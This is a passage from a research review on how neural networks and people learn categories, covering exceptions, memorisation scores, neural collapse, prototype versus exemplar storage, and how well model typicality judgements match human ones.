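Some of the experiments in the previous section varied frequency and difficulty separately. Lampinen's team found that networks learned an easy feature before a hard one even though both were equally common, which counts against frequency being the whole explanation. Frequency could still explain the result if each combination of numbers counts as a separate pattern, because the hard feature, whether four numbers have an odd sum, consists of 16 combinations that each occur in only one example out of 16. The frequency and simplicity explanations therefore make different predictions only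 if someone specifies in advance what counts as a single pattern.

### Do networks learn exceptions early and then lose them?

Exceptions are rare by definition, so on either explanation a network should learn them late. But many children learning English first say "went" correctly, then say "goed" for a while, and later return to "went". Psychologists call this U-shaped learning.

In *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, Sabatelli (2026) looked for the same sequence in small networks. In a quasiregular problem, most cases follow a pattern and some systematically depart from it. The network received a number x between 0 and 1 and had to output sin(2πx), a smooth wave, except that the correct output was 0.8 higher when x was between 0.55 and 0.70. About 15 percent of the 256 training examples were exceptions, and they were present throughout training.

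Sabatelli measured how far the network's output was above the wave in the middle of the exceptional stretch. A gap of 0 would mean the network treated the exceptions as regular cases, and a gap of 0.8 would mean it had learned them fully. On average over 20 runs, the gap was about 0.65 early in training, fell to 0.43 while the network's answers to regular cases were still improving, and then rose towards 0.8. The gap fell by about 0.5 when 2.5 percent of the examples were exceptions, and by almost nothing when 40 percent were.

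Some of the early success may be coincidental. The wave averages about −0.70 over the stretch that Sabatelli measured, so a network that output zero for every input would already have a gap of 0.70 without having learned anything about the exceptions. Sabatelli also tried three other regularities. Two produced the same fall and recovery, and for these an output of zero would again have been close to the right answer. The third produced almost no fall, and there an output of zero would have given a gap of about −0.5, far from 0.8.

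The error on the exceptions fell by a factor of 1.5 to 2 at the start, so the network had learned something useful about that stretch, though possibly only through a rough fit to the whole curve. Training the same network without any exceptions would show how large the early gap is by accident, but Sabatelli does not report that comparison. The evidence for the later stages is stronger, because the network's answers clearly moved towards the regularity before moving away from it.

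### The order of the examples

*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared people and networks on a task where an untrained learner is right half the time. The 207 human participants sorted drawings of bugs into "good" and "bad". The bugs had three features with two possible values each, making eight different bugs. One feature, such as wing shape, gave the right answer for six of them and the wrong answer for the other two.

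Each participant completed five blocks of 48 trials, with feedback after each answer, and then took a test without feedback. For one group, exceptions made up a quarter of the trials in every block. For the second, the proportion rose from none in the first block to half in the last, and for the third it fell from half to none. Over the course of training, all three groups saw each bug equally often. The team also trained 207 small networks, one on each person's exact sequence of trials.

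When the mixture stayed constant, people were right on only 44 percent of the exceptions in the first block, which is worse than guessing, because they were already applying the rule to them. The students who learned nonsense words in Smith and Minda's experiment went through a similar stage. The networks' accuracy on exceptions also stayed below 50 percent until about trial 139. They typically passed 60 percent on the regular bugs after 48 trials and on the exceptions after 144.

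The researchers also worked out which strategy best explained each learner's answers. The table gives the percentage of people and networks that followed two of these strategies in the test.

| Exceptions during training | People: rule and exceptions | People: rule only | Networks: rule and exceptions | Networks: rule only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Became more common | 65.3 | 22.2 | 51.4 | 19.4 |
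| Stayed at a quarter | 44.4 | 30.2 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| Became less common | 19.4 | 56.9 | 29.2 | 58.3 |

Starting with the regular cases helped both people and networks learn the exceptions, possibly because those who did so saw the most exceptions just before the test. To check this in the networks, the team gave each one an extra block in which a quarter of the cases were exceptions. Starting with regular cases still improved accuracy on the exceptions, but by less, about 4 percentage points. Seeing exceptions first no longer did any harm, so the earlier harm in the networks came from what they had seen most recently. People didn't get an extra block, so recency could also explain the harm in their case.

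The networks behaved like people partly because the researchers chose the networks' learning rate and the amount of random noise in their activity to match people's average accuracy. The benefit of starting with regular cases does not depend on that choice, since it appeared for 34 of the 35 settings they tried. In the original test, starting with regular cases raised the networks' accuracy on exceptions by a modest 7 percentage points and lowered their accuracy on the regular bugs by about 2 points.

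Rubruck and colleagues think that learning a simple rule compresses a learner's representation, so that features irrelevant to the rule hardly affect it. A feature that produces almost no activity also produces only weak corrections to the weights, which makes it hard to bring back into use. They measured compression with the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance of the network's activity in one direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variation is in one direction, and 3 if it is spread evenly over three. Networks that ended training with a higher ratio were more accurate on the exceptions, with a correlation of 0.70.

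A second experiment tested this explanation by changing what learners already knew. Before the main task, they sorted a different set of bugs, using either one feature or a combination of two. Practice with one feature left the networks with a participation ratio of 1.09, and practice with two left them with 2.93. In the main task, starting with regular cases improved accuracy on the exceptions by 5.1 points after practice with one feature, but by only 1.8 points after practice with two. When the researchers fixed the networks' internal representations so that practice could not compress them, the benefit was the same after both kinds of practice.

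The 1,027 people in this experiment showed a similar difference. After practice with one feature, starting with regular cases raised the proportion who followed the rule and its exceptions at the end of training from 41.7 to 78.8 percent. After practice with two features, the proportion rose from 51.4 to 73.4 percent. Given the network results, compression is a plausible explanation, but the researchers could not observe people's representations and relied on indirect signs such as response times. The same order may not help every network, because Rubruck and colleagues note that curricula don't reliably improve deep networks in general. Random order remains standard.

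### Why memorise an atypical example?

Learners in the bug experiment saw each exception 30 times, but an unusual kind of case may appear only once in a large collection of photographs. Networks still tend to learn the label of such a case. This puzzled researchers for years because, according to textbook theory, memorising odd examples harms performance on new ones.

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argues that memorising can be necessary for good accuracy. A class such as "bird" contains many subgroups, for example different species photographed from different angles. A few subgroups are common and many are rare, which statisticians call a long tail. If a subgroup makes up about 1/n of all cases, a training set of n examples will contain about one member of it. If the learner can't work out that member's label from the other examples, it has to memorise the label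 to do well on the rest of the subgroup. Each such subgroup has very little effect on overall accuracy, but together they can make up a good part of the cases the learner will face.

Feldman defines memorisation by comparing what happens with and without the example. For training example i, the memorisation score is

mem(i) = Pr(network gives i its label, if i was in training) − Pr(network gives i its label, if i was left out)

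The probabilities are over the random parts of training, such as the starting weights. If a network gives a picture its label 95 percent of the time when trained on it, and 15 percent of the time when trained without it, the score is 0.80. A typical robin would have a score near zero, because the network can learn to predict its label from the other robins.

He also calculated that, in his basic model, every example that appears only once and that the learner gets wrong adds at least τ₁ to the learner's expected error on new cases. Here τ₁ is the average frequency of a subgroup that appeared exactly once in training. In one illustration, there are 50,000 subgroups, the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i, and the training set has n = 50,000 examples. Then τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17 percent of the examples are the only members of their subgroup. If there are ten equally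 common classes and the learner guesses the labels of these examples, its error rate will be about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible learner's.

This argument assumes that the learner can't infer a rare subgroup's label from other subgroups. A network that already responds to feathers and beaks might recognise an unusual bird without having seen one like it, in which case it wouldn't need to memorise that kind of bird.

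### The test on ImageNet

*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) tested the argument on real pictures. Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70 percent of ImageNet, so for every picture they could compare the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. This avoided retraining a network many times without each example in turn, which would have taken millions of training runs.

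About 32 percent of the training pictures had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing all of them lowered accuracy on new pictures by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points when the same number of pictures were removed at random. The memorised pictures were more useful than average, and the comparison probably understates the difference, since about a third of the randomly chosen pictures would also have had high scores.

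More specifically, if Feldman's argument is right, memorising one picture should help with a few others like it. The researchers searched for pairs in which a high-scoring training picture raised accuracy on a test picture of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. In ImageNet they found 1,641 such pairs, which involved 2.9 percent of the test pictures. Most of those test pictures depended strongly on just one training picture.

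CIFAR-100 is a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Removing the training pictures in such pairs, at most about 1,000 out of 50,000, lowered accuracy from 76.1 to 73.5 percent. Nearly all of the loss came from the test pictures in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72 to 45 percent.

Some of this benefit is less impressive than it sounds because it comes from near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, and CIFAR-100 is known to have many of these. When a training picture raised accuracy on a test picture by more than 40 points, the two were almost always such a pair. But more than 80 percent of the effects were smaller, and most of those pairs looked alike without coming from the same series, which is the kind of similarity Feldman's argument depends on.

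Methods that limit memorisation should therefore reduce accuracy most on rare subgroups. One such method, differentially private training, protects the people the data describe by limiting how much any single example can influence the network. Feldman cites an experiment in which it lowered overall accuracy from 99.2 to 98 percent on handwritten digits, and from 92.8 to 82.7 percent on photographs of house numbers. The method also adds random noise to training, so these figures don't show how much of the drop came from preventing memorisation.

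The researchers calculated all of these scores after training, so we can't use them to tell when a network memorised an example. But research on the order of learning suggests that networks learn unusual examples late. Mangalam and Prabhu found in 2019 that deep networks first learn the CIFAR pictures that simpler models can also classify, and then the harder ones.

### Using memorised cases in new combinations

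Memorising an example may also help a model with cases that don't look much like it. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) proved this in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* for a linear model in which each example combines a few features from a very large set. If a rare feature appears in only one training example, and all the other features in that example are common, the model can work out the rare feature's contribution by subtracting theirs. It can then give good answers for examples that combine several rare features, even if those features never occurred together in training.

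They also trained networks to add the values of three pictured digits. Ten unfamiliar written characters, each with a value from 0 to 9, appeared only once in the training data. The test combined two of these characters in the same sum, which never happened in training. The simplest network that processed each picture separately and then added the results had a test loss of 0.18. Strong weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero and discourages memorisation, raised its loss to 2.87.

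Memorisation helped only when the network's design kept the memorised parts separate enough to recombine. A network that mixed the three pictures from its first layer learned the training examples almost perfectly but had a test loss of about 23. The test used the same character images as the training data, so the experiment shows that a network can reuse a memorised image in a new sum, but not that it would recognise a new drawing of the same character.

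### Atypical or mislabelled?

A memorisation score measures only how hard an example is to predict from the other examples, so a high score does not mean that the example is worth memorising. Feldman and Zhang looked at the pictures with scores close to 1 and found atypical members of the class, ambiguous pictures and labelling mistakes.

Suppose one training picture shows a penguin labelled "bird", and another shows an unusual kitchen gadget mislabelled "bird". If nothing else in the training set resembles either, both might score 0.8. Memorising the penguin's label will help the system classify other penguins, but memorising the gadget's label will cause errors on similar gadgets. Zhou and colleagues add that a mislabelled rare feature can also cause wrong answers on new combinations that include it.

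Feldman's argument implies that a learner can't avoid this problem by being more selective. It can't tell from a single example whether the example's subgroup is common enough to matter or so rare that it will hardly ever appear again. If wrong labels are uncommon, the label it has seen is the best guess, so on average it does better by memorising all such examples, including some that are useless or wrong.

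More examples of the same kind can resolve the uncertainty. With a second penguin labelled "bird", the network could predict the first one's label without having trained on it, and the first one's score would fall. Several more gadgets labelled "appliance" would provide evidence against the odd label. Mistakes are therefore easier to detect in common subgroups than in rare ones, where removing every high-scoring example would also remove the only penguin.

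## Does a network store a prototype, its examples or something else?

In 1690 John Locke asked what people have in mind when they think of triangles in general. The idea has to cover equilateral triangles and triangles with three unequal sides, but any triangle they picture has one particular shape. Locke concluded that the general idea must be "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley mocked this because nobody can picture a figure with inconsistent properties. He and David Hume thought that people reason about a particular triangle and let it stand for the rest, ignoring its size and exact angles. In modern terms, Locke's view is closer to storing a summary, while Berkeley and Hume's is closer to storing examples.

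Buckner argues in *Empiricism without Magic* (2018) that Locke's and Hume's views both lacked a mechanism. Locke did not explain how the mind knows which details to leave out, and Hume attributed the choice of suitable examples to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul". Buckner proposes that a layered network transforms its input step by step until most of the variation irrelevant to the category is gone. He calls this transformational abstraction and thinks the visual areas of the brain do something similar.

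### Removing irrelevant differences

Two pictures of the same thing can show it at very different sizes, positions and angles. Pixel by pixel, a picture of a cat from the front may be more similar to one of a dog from the front than to one of a cat from behind. Buckner borrows a comparison from neuroscience, in which the categories are like sheets of paper crumpled into one ball. Each layer of the network unfolds them a little, until a simple boundary can separate cats from dogs.

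In the image networks Buckner discusses, two operations are mostly responsible for tolerating changes such as a shift in an edge's position. A filter computes the same weighted sum at every position in the picture, so it can detect a vertical edge anywhere. Pooling then combines the results from neighbouring positions, often by keeping only the largest. Suppose the filter gives 0, 9, 0 and 0 at four neighbouring positions in one picture, and 0, 0, 9 and 0 in another where the edge is slightly further right. Keeping the largest gives 9 for both, so the next layer receives the same information from each. After many such layers, the network can tolerate much larger changes.

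On this account, the general idea of a triangle is a region in the space of the network's representations. Triangles of every shape fall inside the region, but it isn't a picture of any of them, which is a sensible way to read Locke's remark. Buckner adds that a system able to run the transformations in reverse could start from the region and produce particular triangles, as Berkeley and Hume needed. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), a commentary on his later book, accepts that some networks can generate a picture from an abstract representation. It objects that this doesn't explain how repeatedly hearing bells before meals makes the thought of a bell lead to the thought of food, which is a different problem of Hume's.

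Buckner's account explains how very different pictures can end up with similar representations. But the network may not remove the right differences, since which ones matter depends on its training. In the hummingbird classifiers, the last layer still represented the feeder because the feeder helped to predict the label.

### Is similarity enough for a concept?

Lopes (2023), in *Can Deep CNNs Avoid Infinite Regress/Circularity in Content Constitution?*, argues that no amount of this processing can produce a concept. The argument comes from the philosopher Edmund Husserl, and Jerry Fodor later made a similar one. A red triangle resembles a red square in one respect and a green triangle in another, and we can't say what the first respect is without mentioning redness. If the network has only similarity to work with, redness can only mean similarity to earlier red things, and we then have to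 say in what respect those were similar. Either this question recurs forever, or the explanation assumes the concept it was supposed to explain.

Lopes also holds that a concept must stay exactly the same from one thought to the next to be used in logic. Similarity comes in degrees and does not guarantee this. He proposes keeping networks to explain similarity judgements and adding a second system with symbols for identity, negation and words such as "all".

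The regress is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a learner must first notice the respect in which things are alike. It is less of a problem for a network, because a filter's weights determine which pictures it treats alike. A filter for vertical edges, for example, doesn't need a prior idea of verticality. The theories of reference in the first section address the separate question of what the resulting group refers to, and they appeal to causes, history or use rather than to more similarity.

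Lopes's point about logic is harder to answer. A classifier can output "triangle" for every triangle it is shown, but it can't use that output to infer that the figure has three sides. The argument therefore counts against the claim that such networks have concepts in the demanding sense, which requires that concepts can be freely combined. Buckner does not make that claim, and says he is explaining only how a system represents categories.

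### Neural collapse

In 2020 Vardan Papyan and colleagues described a pattern, which they called neural collapse, in how image classifiers arrange the members of a category. It appears when training continues after the network classifies every training picture correctly. The loss can still fall at that stage, as the network becomes more confident in its correct answers.

Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, describe four changes in the activity just before the output. To begin with, the representations of each class's training pictures shrink towards the average for that class. The class averages also become equally distant from their common centre, and spread out until the angle between any two is the same and as large as possible. For C classes, the cosine of that angle is

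cos θ = −1 / (C − 1)

which gives 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten.

The average cosine alone does not show this even spread. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, proves that whenever the class averages are equally far from their centre, their cosines must average −1/(C − 1). For example, four points at the corners of a square have four pairs at 90 degrees and two at 180, so their average cosine is −1/3, the same as for four evenly spread points. Researchers therefore have to check that the individual angles are equal. Abrahao says that relying on the average invalidated some of his own earlier results.

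The third change concerns the weights of the last layer. The network scores each class by multiplying the activity by that class's weights and adding up the results. Late in training, each class's weights come to point in the same direction as its average. The fourth change then follows. If h is the representation of a new picture and m_c is the average for class c, both measured from the common centre, the squared distance between them is

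‖h − m_c‖² = ‖h‖² − 2 h·m_c + ‖m_c‖²

The first term is the same for every class. The last term is too, because the averages are equally far from the centre. The class with the highest h·m_c is therefore the class with the nearest average. The network now classifies a picture by choosing the class with the nearest average, apart from the effect of any constants in the last layer that favour one class over another.

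### Is the class average a prototype?

Choosing the nearest average is the prototype rule from the psychology of categories. Networks also seem to use a version of it early in training, when their answers depend on average pixel values. But in neural collapse, the averages are of representations that training has arranged to keep the classes apart.

Evenly spread averages describe the categories poorly. A useful summary of cats would be more like a summary of dogs than a summary of trucks, but these averages place cats exactly as far from dogs as from trucks. Complete collapse would also remove typicality, since a penguin's representation would be at the same point as a robin's. Rosch's prototypes, by contrast, reflect the features that members share, and some members are closer to them than others.

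Neural collapse can occur even when the pictures in a class have nothing in common. A standard mathematical explanation treats each training picture's representation as a list of numbers that training can set freely. Under various assumptions, the collapsed arrangement then has the lowest loss, whatever the pictures look like. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) cites experimental support from networks trained on random labels. The representations of unrelated pictures can therefore cluster around a class average, although the pictures share nothing that a prototype could summarise.

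### What survives inside a class

Yang and colleagues tested whether the labels fully determine a network's representations. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 photographs into five pairs of largely unrelated classes, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships. They then trained an 18-layer network using only the five merged labels until its representations formed five tight clusters, as neural collapse predicts.

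Each cluster still contained two smaller ones, which matched the original classes. To measure the match, the researchers used a clustering method to split each merged class in two without using the original labels, then trained a simple classifier on the resulting ten groups. It classified 93 percent of new photographs correctly, nearly as many as the same kind of network does when trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters remained even after 1,000 passes through the training data.

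The content of the pictures shaped the network's representations first, and the labels reshaped them later. When the network had only five labels to learn, its representations formed ten clusters before grouping into five. In another test, the team split each original class at random into two labels, and the representations again formed ten clusters before separating into twenty.

The network therefore seems to store a merged class such as "airplane or dog" less as one prototype than as several averages, as clustering models in psychology can. However, airplanes and dogs look very different, and the researchers set the clustering method to find two groups. More similar subgroups may be harder to recover.

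Neural collapse also describes training pictures better than new ones. Yang and colleagues cite one study that found it only in training pictures and another that also found it in new pictures and new classes. These results may depend on how much collapse a researcher requires, since new pictures can move closer to the class averages without reaching them.

### Why language models are different

A language model is also a classifier, because it chooses the next token from a fixed vocabulary. Each token is a class, and its members are all the contexts that the token follows. Wu and Papyan point out that this task meets none of the four conditions under which researchers expect neural collapse.

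A representation with d numbers can hold at most d + 1 evenly spread averages. Wu and Papyan trained models on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by other language models. The stories contain 29,233 different tokens, but the largest representations had only 1,024 numbers. For the averages to spread evenly, the classes should also be equally common, but some tokens appear more often than others. Each context should have only one correct next token, but more than half of the TinyStories sequences begin "Once upon a time", and only three quarters of these continue with a comma. Finally, training should continue until the loss is close to zero, but developers usually stop training a language model long before then.

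Wu and Papyan still found some of the same tendencies in 230 small language models. With larger models and longer training, the contexts for each token clustered more tightly and the averages of these clusters spread more evenly, but the last layer's weights did not align more closely with those averages. Models with more of these tendencies predicted new text better, even when the models differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data.

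The trend towards tighter clusters may be partly an artefact of the measure. Wu and Papyan divided the variation within classes twice by the squared distance between the class averages. Doubling every number in the representations therefore cuts the score to a quarter, even though the clusters are no tighter relative to their separation. Abrahao found that a measure of this form had produced a false trend with model size in an earlier version of his work.

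In the later version, he used percentages of the total variation, which don't depend on scale. He studied 14 models from three families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights), as they processed Wikipedia articles. He grouped their representations by the token that came next, then grouped the tokens into ten broader categories.

| Source of variation | Share in 13 models | Share in GPT-2 XL |
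|---|---|---|
| Different contexts before the same token | 79–91% | 69% |
| Different tokens in the same category | 4–13% | 4% |
| Different categories | 4–12% | 28% |

GPT-2 XL is an odd case because its averages lie almost along a single line. In the other models, the shares showed no consistent trend with size and hardly changed when Abrahao increased the number of tokens from about 500 to about 25,000. A representation in these models therefore depends much more on the particular context than on the token that follows.

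### Does the model need the variation?

One interpretation is that language models are image classifiers that haven't finished collapsing. Abrahao argues that they can't collapse, because the variation holds information they need. Suppose a category contains only the tokens "red" and "blue". If w_red and w_blue are their weights in the last layer, and h is the representation of the context, the model's probabilities satisfy

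p(red) / p(blue) = e^((w_red − w_blue)·h)

If h were the same in every context where a color comes next, this ratio would never change. The model would give "red" the same probability after "the clear sky was" as after "the ripe tomato was". It needs different representations of these contexts to make different predictions.

For categories of two tokens, Abrahao proves that the variation is at least proportional to the conditional mutual information, which is how much the context reduces uncertainty about the token once the category is known. If "red" and "blue" are equally common and the context always determines which is right, this information is log 2, or about 0.69. It is zero if the context doesn't help predict which is right. Abrahao has not proved this lower bound for larger categories.

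His measurements support part of the argument. In all 16 combinations of model and grouping that he first tested, categories in which context mattered more also had more variation between the averages of their tokens. But the total variation did not follow this pattern, and differences between the averages account for only 4 to 13 percent of it. The proof shows that a model needs some variation, not that it needs all of the 79 to 91 percent that comes from context. Some of that could serve other purposes, such as predicting later words, or have no use.

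As the Pythia models trained, the share due to categories rose suddenly within the first 64 steps, peaked at 15 to 21 percent within the first thousand, and fell to 5 to 7 percent by the middle of training. It then partly recovered in four of the six model sizes tested. The early rise fits the finding that networks learn broad distinctions first, but here the broad structure became less prominent as the models learned more.

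Abrahao's classes, however, are not concepts in the everyday sense. The contexts that come before the word "bird" have something in common, but they are not examples of birds. His results show that a language model doesn't reduce the contexts before each token to one average, but they don't show how it stores information about birds.

### Averages against examples

A more direct approach is to build both kinds of storage and compare them. Vera (2026), in *Lexical Consensus*, did this with nonsense words from Lewis Carroll, such as "slithy" and "vorpal". A pretrained image network with fixed weights turned photographs into representations. Simple learners then received five example pictures for each of three words.

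One learner stored the average of the five representations, and another stored the examples themselves. A third used logistic regression, which finds the weighted sum of the numbers in the representation that best separates one word's pictures from those of the other words. Vera tested them in two ways. In naming, the learner received a new picture and chose a word. In retrieval, it received a word and had to pick a matching picture from ten candidates. The wrong candidates looked similar by design.

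Some words covered one ordinary class, such as frogs. Others covered two classes, which were close together, moderately far apart or very far apart in the network's representations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| What the word covered | Naming: average | Naming: examples | Retrieval: average | Retrieval: examples | Retrieval: logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class | 94.3 | 93.2 | 46.5 | 49.7 | 61.6 |
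| Two close classes | 84.7 | 83.3 | 30.6 | 38.0 | 44.8 |
| Two moderately distant classes | 65.4 | 65.0 | 27.4 | 34.1 | 38.7 |
| Two very distant classes | 53.0 | 52.9 | 30.4 | 35.2 | 40.4 |

The average and the examples did equally well at naming, but the examples did 3 to 7 percentage points better at retrieval. To see why, suppose a word's examples form two groups, at positions 0 and 10 on a line, so their average is 5. The candidates for retrieval are a true member at 1 and a wrong picture at 4. The average is closer to the wrong picture, but the stored examples at 0 are closer to the true member. In naming, the average only has to be closer to the new picture than the other words' averages are, so it can do well even if it resembles no real member.

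Logistic regression, which did best in this retrieval test, stores only a set of weights, as does the last layer of an ordinary classifier. So even a simple learner can store something other than an average or the examples.

Vera also tested whether a word was easier to learn when its two classes were similar in appearance or in meaning. In a larger set of 100 pairs, learners named about 88 percent of pictures correctly when the two classes looked similar and about 82 percent when they did not. Similarity in meaning, measured with a database of word relations, made no significant difference once Vera accounted for visual similarity. This supports Buckner's emphasis on the space of representations, at least for learners that can't change that space.

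The experiment compares rules that Vera added to a finished network. It shows that stored examples can keep useful information that an average loses, but it doesn't show that the network itself stores examples.

### Can behaviour tell them apart?

Watching a network learn may show what it stores. In 2026 Jasper Jian and Christopher Manning studied how GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, learned groups of verbs. Verbs such as "give" and "sell" tend to come before different words than verbs such as "go" and "walk" do. The model began to distinguish these two groups about 50 training steps before it clearly distinguished the verbs within each group. A simple program that only counted words made these distinctions in the reverse order. Jian and Manning concluded that GPT-2 learns abstractions first.

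Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, tested this reasoning with learners that could not form abstractions at all. Each learner kept a separate record for every verb and never used what it had seen with one verb to predict what would follow another. After n observations of a verb, it estimated the probability that a token t comes next as

p(t) = (count of t + k) / (n + k · V)

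where V is the size of the vocabulary, here 1,000. The setting k acts like k imaginary sightings of every token before learning begins. With k = 0.01, one real sighting makes a token 101 times as likely as a token the learner has never seen. With k = 1, it makes it only twice as likely.

The value of k changed the apparent order of learning. When k was 0.1 or less, individual verbs separated first in about 98 to 99 percent of simulations. At 0.5, the two orders were about equally common. At 1, the groups separated first in 70 percent and the individual verbs in 17 percent. A learner with no knowledge of groups could therefore appear to learn the groups first.

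The tests partly explain this. Jian and Manning counted groups as distinct once enough verbs were reliably closer to members of their own group than to the other group, however small the differences were. They counted individual verbs as distinct only when the average difference between them exceeded a fixed size. A learner that changes its estimates slowly has only small differences between verbs at first, so it can pass the first test well before the second. With a low k, a few chance observations make every verb look different immediately.

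These simulations show that the order of learning is weak evidence about whether GPT-2 memorises verbs separately. A test with a new verb would rule out these learners, since they can't use anything learned from other verbs. It would not rule out exemplar models in general, because the ones in psychology generalise to new cases based on their similarity to stored ones.

There is also a mathematical reason why the two kinds of storage can be hard to distinguish. Suppose a learner measures similarity by multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results, as the last layer of a network does. If a category has n stored examples x_j with an average of m, the total similarity of a new case x to the examples is

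Σ x·x_j = x·(Σ x_j) = n · (x·m)

If similarity is measured by a dot product, adding up the similarities between a new input x and each of a class's n examples gives exactly the same result as multiplying x's similarity to their average by n. The two rules can differ only if the learner measures similarity in some other way, such as with the exponential formula in the psychological models. Even then, they agree if neural collapse is complete and the classes are equally large, because every stored example is at its class average.

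Psychologists can use exceptions like Smith and Minda's to distinguish a prototype rule from one that stores examples because they assume a fixed list of features. A deep network can change the features, so its earlier layers could move a memorised exception close to the average of its own category. The last layer could then classify the exception correctly by choosing the nearest average. From its classifications alone, the network would seem to have stored the example, but its last layer would look like a prototype rule.

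Houghton and Kapatsinski suggest that the distinction between storing a prototype and storing examples may not be well defined for networks. Part of what a model learns about "give" is which words tend to follow it, and many of these also follow "sell". The same weights can record both the individual verb and what it shares with other verbs in its group. Memorisation scores can still measure how much a network's answer to an example depends on having trained on it, but a high score does not mean that the network kept a separate copy of the example.

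## Do models form the same concepts as people and as each other?

Two systems can agree about a category's members even if they store the category differently or disagree about which members are typical. For example, a model might correctly classify both robins and penguins as birds but treat the penguin as the more typical bird. Researchers therefore compare models with people on both membership and typicality.

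### Measuring typicality in a model

There are three common ways to get a typicality score from a model. Researchers who can inspect its representations measure how close an item is to its category, usually with cosine similarity:

cos(x, c) = x·c / (‖x‖ · ‖c‖)

Here x is the representation of an item, such as "robin", and c is either the representation of the word "bird" or the average representation of the category's members. The value is 1 when x and c point in the same direction. Researchers can also compare the probabilities that a language model gives to sentences such as "a robin is a bird" and "a penguin is a bird", or ask the model for a rating.

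The human scores vary too. In some studies people rated items, as in Rosch's experiments. In others they listed as many members of a category as they could, often in 30 seconds, and an item's score was the share of people who named it. Researchers then usually compare the two orderings with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ d² / (n · (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. Suppose people rank five birds in the order robin, sparrow, eagle, chicken, penguin. A model that moves the robin to fourth place and keeps the others in order scores 0.4.

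For some years, language models did not do much better than that. In 2021 Kanishka Misra and colleagues tested them with sentences such as "football is a sport" and found correlations from 0.24 to 0.41, as Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) report in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*.

### Words and pictures

Vemuri, Shah and Varma (2024), in *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?*, compared language models and image networks on 27 categories. The human scores came from 250 people who listed members of each category. For most models, the team measured the cosine between each item and the average of its category. The table gives some of the correlations, averaged over the categories.

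| Model | What it received | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | Names | 0.43 |
| GloVe | Names | 0.42 |
| XLNet | Names | 0.09 |
| ViT-Huge | Pictures | 0.15 |
| AlexNet | Pictures | 0.14 |
| MiniLM and AlexNet together | Names and pictures | 0.50 |
| CLIP | Names | 0.41 |
| CLIP | Pictures | 0.27 |

MiniLM was the best language model in the comparison, and ViT-Huge was the best vision model. GloVe and AlexNet came close to them despite being among the oldest models tested, so newer designs had little advantage.

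The gain from combining two models is hard to interpret. For each category, the team chose how much weight to give each model by fitting the same human scores used to test the combination. Adding a second predictor can't make such a fit worse, so part of the rise from 0.43 to 0.50 could have appeared even with an uninformative image network. The image networks' low scores may also understate what they represent. How often people name a bird depends partly on how familiar its name is, which a network can't learn from photographs. The scores also depend on which photographs are used. In a pilot test on birds, one network's correlation was 0.24 when the team averaged several pictures of each species, but ranged from −0.25 to 0.47 when they used one random picture of each.

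A more suitable test for image networks is to ask people about the pictures themselves. In an experiment by Fritz Günther and colleagues, people saw five pictures from one category and chose the most and the least typical. Inbar and Golan (2025), in *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*, tried to predict these choices for 785 categories. They paired each of five vision transformers, trained on different tasks, with each of three rules: closeness to the category's average, closeness to its stored examples, and the kind of weighted sum that ordinary classifiers use.

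The most accurate of the 15 combinations, the average rule with a network trained to classify ImageNet pictures, predicted both choices correctly 15.3 percent of the time. Guessing would be right 5 percent of the time, since there are 20 possible pairs of choices, and predicting one person's choices from other people's is right about 33 percent of the time. The best combination was not reliably better than all the others, so the result doesn't show whether people compare pictures with an average or with stored examples. The weighted-sum rule was clearly the best at naming the category, but not at predicting typicality.

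### Asking for a rating

Correlations are higher when researchers ask a chatbot directly. Pedrotti and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which ChatGPT's ratings correlated with people's at 0.60 to 0.64. Gupta, Haarer and colleagues, in *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*, extended this approach to five languages and eight categories. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to answer as a 35-year-old living in the relevant country, explained what typicality is, and averaged ten ratings for each item. The human scores came from earlier studies in which people listed members of each category.

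| Language | Correlation with people | Estimated share of training data | Who supplied the human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.74 | 2.9% | 200 students |
| English | 0.69 | 28% | 246 adults |
| German | 0.46 | 1.8% | 20 people |
| Spanish | 0.44 | 2.8% | 284 students |
| Portuguese | 0.17 | 2.3% | Over 300 children |

Some of the differences probably arise because the human studies were done differently. The Portuguese scores, for example, came from children as young as three, while the model was answering as an adult. The amount of training text doesn't explain the differences, since French and Spanish make up almost equal shares of it.

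People who speak different languages also disagree. The English and French scores correlated at 0.71, but for vegetables the median correlation between two languages was only about 0.15. These figures are rough because they use only the items that appeared in all five studies, often about ten per category. Still, people don't all share one concept of a vegetable that a model could match.

A good rating also doesn't show that the model's own categories centre on typical members. The prompt included the fact that people recognise a robin as a bird faster than they do a penguin, and the training text may have included published typicality scores.

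Pedrotti and colleagues avoided the problem of published scores by collecting new ones that they had not yet released when the models they tested were trained. They asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs or drinking glasses. For each thing, they made one sentence with the kind people thought of most readily, like "a glass tumbler is a type of glass", and one with the kind people thought of least readily, like "a shot glass is a type of glass". They then checked which sentence each model gave the higher probability per token.

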